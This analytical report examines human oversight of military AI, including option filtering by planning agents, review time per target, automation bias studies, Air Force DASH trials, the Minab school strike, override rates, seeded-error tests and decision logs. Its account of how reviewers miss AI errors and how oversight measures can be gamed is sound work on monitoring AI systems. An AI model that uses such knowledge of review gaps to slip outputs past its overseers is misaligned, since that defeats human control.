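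The Pentagon has also begun a trial of AI for managing classification (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Classification limits who may read a document. If one program classified a report and another sent allies every document with that classification, the report could reach an ally without anyone deciding to release it.

Withdrawing a report does not make its readers forget it, so a person should normally review each report before the agency releases it. A warning of an incoming missile is an exception, and could go out immediately, labeled as unreviewed.

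### A free choice among three plans

With a planning tool, it matters who sets the assumptions, who discards courses of action and who decides how simulated outcomes are scored. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that such tools can rank courses of action as well as generate them. Somebody has to choose the ranking criteria, and scoring plans by ships lost will favor different plans than scoring them by days saved.

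The Army tested an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can use it to generate and compare options, and can sketch on a shared map to show the AI agents what they intend. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) leaves to future work how generative AI shifts the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs. A laboratory can reasonably study those effects after it builds the tool, but a headquarters that uses such a tool for real plans needs the answer sooner, because those responsibilities include the authority to make decisions.

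For example, suppose a headquarters has to resupply an island garrison while an enemy threatens the shipping lanes. An AI agent drafts 40 plans and simulates each one. It discards 25 because they need ships the command doesn't have, and 12 more because the supplies would arrive after day six, when its database shows the garrison running out of fuel. The commander sees the remaining three plans, which have an 18, 24 and 30 percent chance of losing a ship, and chooses the first after an hour of questions.

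One of the 12 late plans takes a slower, sheltered route and would arrive on day eight with a 3 percent chance of losing a ship. A tanker visited the island last week, so the fuel figure is out of date and the garrison can now hold out until day twelve. If the commander had known this, the slow plan would have been the obvious choice. A human was in the loop and chose freely and sensibly, but that plan was no longer among the options.

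The logistics officer could have been required to confirm the fuel figure before the agent used it as a deadline. That would have been enough, and the commander would not have had to read 37 rejected plans. Alternatively, the chief of plans could have required the tool to report how much each limit added to the risk: "Allowing two more days would cut the risk from 18 percent to 3 percent." Anyone who read that would have asked how firm the deadline was.

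### Whether the menu settles the decision

Whoever controls the options a person chooses from may also control the decision. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a system can keep a human nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the available options. It lists six kinds of control that a military needs over an AI-supported decision, and final approval is only one of them. The others include control over how tasks are divided among software modules, when the model changes and what gets logged.

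This would be too strong as a general rule. The commander in the example still chose a much better plan than the worst one offered, and could have refused all three. How much the list of options matters depends on how different they are and whether the person choosing can tell that something is missing. The agent would practically have made the decision if it had offered one plausible plan and two hopeless ones, but the commander would have had a real choice if it had offered the best plan of every kind, including the slow one. A commander with time to send the list back also has more control than one who must answer in minutes.

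The problem can also arise without outside suppliers. Even if the Pentagon had owned the model, the data and the logs, the old fuel figure would still have ruled out the slow plan.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* goes further and warns of "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". It argues that responsibility is meaningful only if it attaches to a judgment the commander actually makes. "Laundering" seems too harsh a word for the commander in the example, who did compare three plans. But nobody exercised judgment about the deadline, and an investigator would not find a person who set it.

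### Human staffs filter options too

Defenders of these tools can reply that no commander has ever seen every option or every report. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. CSIS notes that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anybody reviewing the footage. A tired human planner could also have used the old fuel figure. The tools should be compared with the staffs that commanders actually had, and software can examine far more material than those staffs could.

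Language models also produce more to filter. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026). No commander can consider 5,000 targets a day, so people or software must cut the list. Votel knew that his staff had left material unexamined, but a commander whose AI agents have scanned every available source may assume that anything missing from the options was considered and rejected for a good reason.

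The main reply is that a commander can question staff officers and hold them responsible. In the example, a human planner might have admitted, when asked about the deadline, that the fuel figure looked old. A logistics officer who had heard about the tanker might have spoken up without being asked. Nichols (2026) wants the Pentagon to organize agents under commanders, but accepts part of this reply in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Nichols writes that ordering a person into a position makes that person answerable but ordering an agent does not, so commanders must own every authority and risk. In the example, the commander would take the blame for a fuel figure that nobody had checked.

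People can question an agent too. They could use a good log to see exactly when it dropped the slow plan and which rule it applied, perhaps more reliably than by relying on a planner's memory. It is harder to know when to ask. When a staff officer does hard work well, that is usually a fair sign that the easy work is sound, but the same may not be true of an agent. Nichols cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

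A staff also has the advantage of being a group. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with a wide range of expertise. Clark said AI may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision. The checks work because a lawyer, a pilot and a logistics officer look for different faults in the same plan, and each is responsible for a different part of it. A tool could imitate this with a "legal agent" and a "logistics agent", but if they ran on the same model and used the same database, both could miss the same error in a fuel figure.

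Clark's argument has limits. Human planners share blind spots, and junior officers may keep quiet in front of a general. Some of an agent's choices, such as a day-six deadline, would also be easy to see in a log, though a model's reasons for treating a report as unimportant might not be. But the long history of human staff work is only limited reassurance about agents, especially if Scale AI is right that they mark a "definitive break" from earlier software, which sped up command without changing its nature.

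A command could keep some of the checks, even if agents did the drafting, by keeping the experts and giving each of them authority over a specific decision. The logistics officer would confirm the supply figures, and the lawyer would control changes to the no-strike list. These checks would take time, so Agent Network could not deliver fully checked options within seconds.

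## How closely people review what the system produces

A logistics officer can have the right to confirm a garrison's fuel figure and still click "confirm" without calling the garrison. Whether that right is useful depends on review depth, meaning how much a person checks before approving something. It has four parts: the time spent on each item, the evidence the reviewer opens, the independence of any second source, and the reviewer's ability to recognize a mistake.

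The time spent on a review is the easiest part to measure, but a long review can still be poor. An officer can spend twenty minutes on a model's fluent summary and learn nothing about a report it left out. Another might find the problem in two minutes by opening the latest satellite image and comparing its date with the date on the file.

Two sources are independent if one could be right when the other is wrong. Suppose a map labels a building as a barracks and a language model's summary also calls it a barracks. If both relied on the same ten-year-old database entry, an officer can't tell whether that entry is still correct by comparing them.

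To review a system's output well, people need to know where it is likely to make mistakes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests of Maven, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those tests are old and concerned image recognition, not language models. But an analyst who had seen only the average accuracy would not have known to distrust detections made in snow.

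Militaries almost never publish figures on how closely people review a system's output. One of the few public figures on review time comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account. No comparable figure exists for US forces, so outsiders have tried to infer review time from the pace of US strikes.

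### A target every 86 seconds

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in sequence over 24 hours, without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each. At the rate given in Stanley's sworn declaration, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, that person would have had about 2.9 minutes for each.

Headquarters staff review targets at the same time, though, not one after another. Fifty reviewers on 12-hour shifts would provide 600 hours of work a day, or 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The table repeats the calculation for other staff sizes and for two much higher rates from earlier sections. Those two rates count targets that software generated or processed, not targets struck. The table assumes that each reviewer spends all 12 hours reviewing targets and that each target needs only one reviewer.

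| Reported rate | Gap if reviewed in sequence | 20 reviewers | 50 reviewers | 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 struck in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 1,000 struck in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 36 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 5,000 processed in a day | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 generated in an hour, if sustained all day | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 90 seconds | 6 minutes |

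The result depends heavily on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. Twenty reviewers would roughly match the size of the 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell that Emelia Probasco of CSET described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), but some people in that cell would have been matching weapons to targets or running the software. If two people had to agree on each target, each reviewer would have half as much time per target.

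The date of the review matters as much as the number of reviewers. Military staffs keep files on possible targets in peacetime, and analysts may have spent days studying some of the buildings that US forces hit on February 28. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign had struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, while Just Security writes that the military reportedly "selected" them in that time. The review could have happened months earlier if US forces only struck the targets that day, but not if they also selected them then.

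The later pace of the war suggests that much of the first day's list was ready beforehand. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, so the average fell to a little over 400 a day after the first day. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Admiral Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", which sounds as if the command had been working through an existing list. This evidence is only suggestive, because a shortage of munitions or aircraft could also have slowed the strikes.

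A review done early can go out of date. An analyst could have studied a building for three hours in 2024 and correctly identified it as a military office, but a clinic might have moved in by 2026. Someone has to check on the day of the strike whether the finding is still correct, and the short times in the table may describe that check fairly well. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate, but he gave no number.

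If software really generated 1,000 targets an hour all day, even 200 reviewers could not have read a file on each, so software or a simple rule must have done most of the sorting. The figures don't show whether the targets that US forces actually struck were reviewed carefully or carelessly.

### How people check a machine's answer

Even a reviewer with enough time may trust the system's output too readily. Psychologists studied this habit, called automation bias, in pilots and other operators for decades before language models existed.

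Michael Horowitz, who later led the revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to defer to it, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew the most.

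The participants were ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect would probably differ among trained officers. The shape of the curve is more relevant to the Pentagon, because if it holds among headquarters staff, a short introductory course could move them from mild suspicion into the most trusting group. Going by Stanley's figures of 1.2 million GenAI.mil users and 30,000 people trained, many users have probably had little or no instruction.

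Experienced people can also trust a machine too little. Several years ago the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in at least one case the pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced that it would be dangerous. A headquarters that wants good review has to avoid both too much trust and too little, and a general warning to be skeptical might only replace the first error with the second.

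Unlike an aircraft-recognition aid, a language model can supply a persuasive argument with its answer, which can make its errors harder to catch. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true, using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The people who read explanations were faster than those who used search and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Giving people both explanations and search results was no better than giving them search results alone.

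That last result matters for any plan to have officers check a summary against its sources. The participants had independent evidence on the screen and gained nothing from also seeing the model's explanation. However, they were online workers rather than specialists, and an imagery analyst has much more expertise in reading a photograph than they had in reading search results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating a model's answers critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on every case. The other half could consult ChatGPT advice into which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six cases.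 The doctors with correct advice scored 85 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73 percent.

The design resembles a seeded-error test, which places known mistakes among the outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. The study had no group without AI, so the difference in scores combines the harm of receiving bad advice on three cases with the loss of good advice on them. The sample was also small. Still, the doctors were qualified, trained to be critical, and had about twelve and a half minutes for each case, which is close to what 20 reviewers would have had for each of 1,000 targets in a day.

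The finding most likely to apply to military staff is that expertise and a short course do not remove the problem. The exact scores will not carry over, because the conditions differ. A doctor in an experiment works alone on a written case, while a military target normally goes through several people, and a lawyer may catch what an analyst has missed. But military staff may also be tired, under attack or under pressure from a general to deliver the target list.

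### The Air Force's DASH trials

The most relevant publicly reported military experiments are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers spend two weeks with military crews near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, building tools for one part of battle management and comparing the results with what crews produce on their own.

The second trial, in July 2025, involved six companies and one military team and focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Developers watched crews do the job without software, built their tools, and then compared crews working with and without them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that recommendations arrived in under ten seconds and were as accurate as those made by humans. Two of the companies each produced more than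 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions for each problem. At one minute per solution, a crew would need 100 hours to review what one company produced in a single hour. In practice a crew needs only one good answer to each problem and would not review them all, so something has to decide which few of the 300 the crew sees. According to the release, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Without that adjustment, a person choosing among the tool's recommendations at random would have picked an invalid one three times in ten.

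Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, was more cautious than the release. He told The War Zone that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one example he gave, the software had assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud.

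Any trained weapons officer knows that cloud can block an infrared sensor, but to catch the mistake, the officer has to look up the weather over that target at that hour. A neatly formatted recommendation would not prompt anyone to do that. General Claude expected later versions to account for such factors, and thought two weeks was too short a time to build in checks. Until then, he said, a human would have to stay in the loop to make sure that each option was viable.

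The software outperformed people more clearly in the third trial, in September 2025. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid. The organizers saw no hallucinations (invented facts).

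Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, explained afterwards why the comparison was hard on the human crews. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organizers chose problems outside the crews' normal training and gave them an hour. Most participants knew air operations but had to handle ships and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapons data, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered some of the material. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

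The company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People also simulated the weather by hand, so the trial did not properly retest the kind of mistake that General Claude had described. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores in either account. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

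So the 48 percent is not a measure of how often an experienced staff makes errors in familiar work. The speed difference is much more likely to hold for such a staff, because no amount of training lets a person write a plan in under a minute. The result is also a reason not to assume that a human planner is always safer. In a crisis that nobody has trained for, which is when commanders most need help, the best of these tools might well do better than the people working with it.

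The trials show how well people write their own plans, but not how well they review a machine's. Someone who struggles to write a viable plan may still recognize a bad one. But half of the crews' own plans failed in this setting, so it would be risky to rely on the same crews to find the 3 percent of the machine's plans that were unsound. They would see about 32 good plans for every bad one, and a long run of good plans gives a reviewer some reason to stop checking.

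Henley reports that the operators' trust in the tools rose steadily during the trial. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had started skeptical, found some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her trust was sensible because she knew the drafts were incomplete and expected to finish them. That kind of trust may be harder to maintain with a tool whose drafts look complete.

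The Air Force has released fewer numbers from its 2026 trials. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in May. Ohlund said afterward that the analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions, and he expected human-machine teams to "substantially expand the volume of viable options" for commanders. Henley's later release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes laboratory scientist Elizabeth Frost, who found that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. Neither account includes accuracy figures or any measure of how people checked the output.

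Operators could use the attention they save to check the machine's work more carefully or to handle more options. Ohlund's remark suggests the second. The Air Force is well placed to find out which happens. In the later trial, its laboratory ran software that displayed each run's progress in real time, and in the second DASH trial, human-performance specialists collected data on the operators' performance and workload. They could have slipped ten unworkable plans into the machine's output and counted how many the crews approved.

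### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor's article. The school was one of hundreds of sites in an opening bombardment that US forces planned with the help of the Maven Smart System.

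The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a review of the intelligence side of the case, according to CNN reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On July 13, members of Congress called for the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them when O'Connor's article appeared on November 26, almost nine months after the strike.

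Public knowledge therefore comes from reporters and their unnamed sources. Several outlets have cited US officials who confirmed that American forces carried out the strike. These outlets attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Just Security writes that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, but notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

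A report of over-reliance on AI does not establish that the AI made an error. Suppose a database still listed the building as military, the software correctly displayed that entry, and an officer assumed it was current. The officer would have relied too much on software that worked as designed. Alternatively, a model might have omitted a newer report that mentioned the school, which would be a software failure. Or the target may have come from an old list that was never processed by a language model. Nothing published so far is enough to choose among these explanations, and no official account explains which tools, if any, were used on this target.

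The reported warnings that the intelligence was old matter more than the software for judging the human role, because a second, independent check is supposed to produce such warnings. If the reports are right, somebody had already found the problem, and a few more minutes of review per target would not have prevented the strike unless the person with the warning could stop it or reach someone who could. An approval screen might also have left the warning out, so the officer who approved the strike could have reviewed everything on the screen and still not known about it.

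An investigator would want to know the date of the newest image in the file, whether the approving officer saw that date, who received the warnings, and what that person had the authority to do about them. The Pentagon presumably has most of those answers from its interviews. Until it releases them, no side in the argument about military AI can show that Minab supports its case.

### Whether approval amounts to control

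On September 16, 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio summarized the concern as targeting that may move faster than people can authenticate. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write legislation, held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, to examine the effects of military AI on human rights. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

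No current Pentagon official was on the witness list, so nobody at the hearing could describe from the inside how long a review takes. The warning rests on the known pace of strikes and on experience elsewhere; the commission's record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that US officers approved targets without checking them.

Just Security makes a similar point through two questions that are easier to test. Can officers exercise independent judgment if they have to validate hundreds of recommendations on a compressed timeline? And do they have meaningful control if they approve only the final output, without examining the data and assumptions behind it? The results from the doctors in Pakistan suggest that people may not reliably exercise independent judgment even with over twelve minutes per case. The answer to the second question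 depends on where the mistakes arise. An officer looking at a finished recommendation can see that a weapon doesn't suit a target, but probably not that the database is two years old.

Others put the blame on people and institutions. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Essentially no AI was involved, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew had only a few minutes to interpret the data, and they misread it.

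The comparison supports the view that this kind of disaster would still happen without AI, but it is less convincing as a defense of the systems used in Iran. If people could not keep up with the software, commanders chose to run it faster than their staff could review its output, and they could have slowed it down or added reviewers. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries deploy these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. A system built for that purpose can work as programmed and still leave reviewers too little time.

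Larry Lewis founded the center for autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing military tasks can produce the same error faster. Lewis sees the biggest risk in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. A military that doesn't assess the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

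Lewis is right that institutions learn by assessing strikes afterwards. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the Pentagon's resources for assessing civilian harm. But a later assessment can't help people a mistaken strike has already hit, so it can't replace the check before a strike. It can improve that check, though. If an assessment team finds that three strikes relied on old imagery, it can tell reviewers to look at the image dates first, which helps them find mistakes faster.

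Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them. One fairly simple feature could show the date of the newest image beside every target and, if the image is older than a set limit, block the target from moving forward until a named analyst has looked at a new one. Tired officers would not have to remember to check the date, and an analyst who knew the intelligence was old would have a way to stop the strike.

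## Override rates and records of human decisions

A command can count how often people override its software, as when an analyst blocks a target because its newest image is two years old. The override rate is the number of outputs that people reject or materially change, divided by the number they review. If officers review 200 target nominations, reject six and materially change four, the rate is 5 percent. Asking the Pentagon for this rate is tempting because it is a single number that would reveal little about any particular operation.

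No override rate for Maven, Thunderforge or Agent Network appears to be public. Even if the Pentagon published one, readers could not tell from it alone whether the reviewers were making good decisions.

### What counts as "materially changed" and "reviewed"

A command needs a written rule for which edits to a draft order are material, because many fall somewhere between correcting a spelling mistake and moving the aim point to the next building, which is obviously material. The rule could, for example, count any change that affects what US forces attack, when, with which weapon, or who is at risk. Even then, a planner who delays a strike by three hours because the commander has a new idea would add to the override rate, although the software made no mistake.

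People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a pilot study for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged the same 50 errors from an experiment on hospital AI. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error at all, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. All 50 had already been flagged as errors in the experiment, and kappa tends to be low when most items belong in one category, so agreement might be higher on an ordinary mix of correct and incorrect decisions. But if officers disagree nearly as much about targets, a command's override rate will depend partly on which officers were on duty.

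The word "reviewed" is even more ambiguous. Suppose software generates 5,000 candidate targets, discards 4,000 and displays 1,000. Officers open the files on 200 of those and reject 20. The override rate is 10 percent of the files opened, 2 percent of the targets displayed, or 0.4 percent of the targets generated. Only the 10 percent figure is based on targets that officers reviewed in the ordinary sense, but a spokesperson who wanted to show that the software is reliable would prefer one of the lower figures.

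The override rate also depends on what counts as one output. If an officer removes one target from a list of forty, the rate is 2.5 percent when each target counts as an output, or 100 percent when the whole list does. Planning tools make counting harder because they offer several options when the user needs only one. Breaking Defense reported that software in the Air Force trial produced ten plans in about eight seconds. If a crew used one and the other nine counted as overrides, the rate would be 90 percent even if all ten plans were sound. A user may also reject an agent's draft by asking for another, without pressing a "reject" button.

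Some systems choose which outputs a person sees. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A system that sends people only its doubtful outputs should have a higher override rate than one that sends a random sample, even if both make the same number of mistakes. So anyone who publishes an override rate should also publish the share of outputs sent to a person and the rule for choosing them.

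### Two headquarters with almost the same rate

Clear definitions would not be enough. Imagine two headquarters that each review 1,000 outputs and agree exactly on what an override is.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs among the 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 30 | 18 |
| Good outputs that reviewers reject | 18 | 29 |
| **Override rate** | **4.8%** | **4.7%** |
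| Errors that pass | 70 | 2 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 63% | 38% |

Both headquarters could announce that their people override about 5 percent of the software's outputs, but about one approved output in 14 is wrong in Case A, compared with about one in 480 in Case B.

The override rates match because each combines how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewers catch, and how many good outputs they reject.

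Override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of good outputs × mistaken-rejection rate)

For Case A this gives 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048. For Case B it gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.047. Many other combinations produce about the same total, so a reader who knows only the total cannot calculate the parts.

An inspector who checked only the rejected outputs would be misled further. The Case A reviewers would look more competent because most of their rejections were justified, while most of those in Case B were not. That difference is largely due to Case B having so few bad outputs to find.

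An override rate is more useful alongside a measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, "whatever the process document says". When operators do override some outputs, the share of errors they caught can be at most the override rate divided by the error rate. In Case A, that maximum is 48 percent.

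Tech Brew reports that Maven was right about 60 percent of the time in military tests. If analysts had overridden 5 percent of its detections at that accuracy, they would have corrected at most one in eight of the wrong ones. The override rate sets no such limit when the software is wrong less often than people override it. In the Air Force trial that Henley described, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid, so a crew that overrode 5 percent of them could have caught every invalid plan or none.

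A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its output. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so a yearly average could combine the rates for several models with quite different faults. A command would have to count overrides separately for each version.

The override rate would stop being a useful measure if it became a target. Officers told to override more often could reject a few sound plans each week, and officers judged on speed would approve plans they should reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one condition for real oversight that overriding should not harm anyone's career where managers measure how much work gets through. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy tells officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates", as quoted in GovCIO Media's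 *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Every rejection lengthens the cycle, and a unit that rejects much of the software's output will look slow to adopt it.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test can distinguish the two headquarters because it measures the catch rate directly. Testers change one detail in some ordinary products, such as the date of an image, the fuel a ship needs or the label on a clinic. They mix these into the reviewers' normal work, count how many the reviewers catch, and pull back the rest before anyone uses them. With 50 planted errors, the reviewers in Case A would catch about 15 and those in Case B about 45. Chance would shift both numbers a little, but not enough to confuse the two cases.

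The command can then estimate how many errors reviewers missed. In Case A, it examines the 48 rejected outputs and finds that 30 were wrong. If reviewers catch 30 percent of errors, there were about 100, and they missed about 70. In Case B, 18 of the rejected outputs were wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, so there were 20, and they missed 2.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are more obvious, the command will overestimate its reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends creating the planted errors independently of the system under test, including flawless items for comparison, and reporting results separately for each type of error. Officers might catch nearly every unsuitable weapon and almost no outdated database entries, a difference that would not show up in an average. The paper also advises treating the test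 items as sensitive and changing them regularly. An enemy who knew which mistakes the testers look for could design a deception that relies on other mistakes.

Reviewers' own assessments of their performance are no substitute for override rates and records of their decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

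In a live targeting system, a false target planted as a test could lead to a real strike. A headquarters at war should not take that risk, but it could run the test in an exercise or on a copy of yesterday's target list. Officers who know that nothing is at stake may behave differently, though. Planted items are less dangerous in intelligence summaries and supply plans, where software can hold them back before release.

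The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI systems, meaning tests under realistic conditions. It requires testers to evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and to keep a set of test data that the developer never sees and that allows for erroneous inputs. A seeded-error test would fit easily into that program. But the manual sets no measure of overrides and, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI. The Pentagon planned to extend it when testing procedures for such systems matured.

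The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion guidebook on testing during development, calls for tests of "calibrated trust", or trust that matches how reliable a system is. Counting both the planted errors that reviewers miss and the good outputs they reject would measure this.

### Checking approved work later

A command can also check for errors in the outputs that people approved. A second team re-examines a random sample with more time and newer evidence. A sample of 100 would contain about seven errors in Case A and most likely none in Case B.

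*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for companies that use AI to do AI research. For each output, the company would note whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found, how serious they were, and when they were found. A headquarters could adopt this with little change, separating errors found before approval, between approval and execution, and after a strike. The entry on AI help would matter there too, because if officers use a chatbot to check an AI agent's summary, their override rate partly measures how often the two models give different answers.

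Outcomes are a rough guide to the quality of a decision. Most military plans never go into effect, and a bad one can succeed by luck. If an officer wrongly rejects a genuine target, nobody strikes it and the mistake may never be discovered. An assessment team that relies on the original analysts' database may repeat their error. Later checks do cover the mistakes the system really makes, including kinds no tester thought to plant. A command that can use only one method should probably choose planted errors, because those results arrive before a real mistake has hurt anyone.

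### What a log has to hold

An override rate summarizes many decisions, but after a disaster investigators need to reconstruct a single one. In the earlier example, a commander resupplied an island garrison by a risky route because an agent had used an old fuel figure and discarded a much safer plan. If the headquarters kept only the final plan and the commander's signature, an investigator would find nothing wrong. The table shows what else the log would need to include.

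| What the log holds | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the software around it | Whether an update had changed the agent's behavior, and which other headquarters used the same version |
| Instructions, including standing ones from the vendor or the command | Whether a person told the agent to treat day six as a deadline |
| Sources retrieved, as they stood at the time, and any the agent could not open | That the fuel figure was older than the tanker's visit |
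| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Whether the simulations used the right ships and speeds |
| Options discarded, and the rule applied to each | That the agent dropped the slow plan because it arrived on day eight |
| What the screen showed | Whether the commander could see the deadline and the age of the fuel figure |
| Each person's actions, with times | What the commander opened and changed, and how long the approval took |

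The log has to keep copies of the sources, not just links. Somebody will eventually correct the fuel figure, and an investigator who followed a link a month later would see the new number. Keeping copies is a bigger job in a real command. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting cited by CSIS, and industry sources say the number has since grown a lot. Rerunning the agent can't replace the log, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version.

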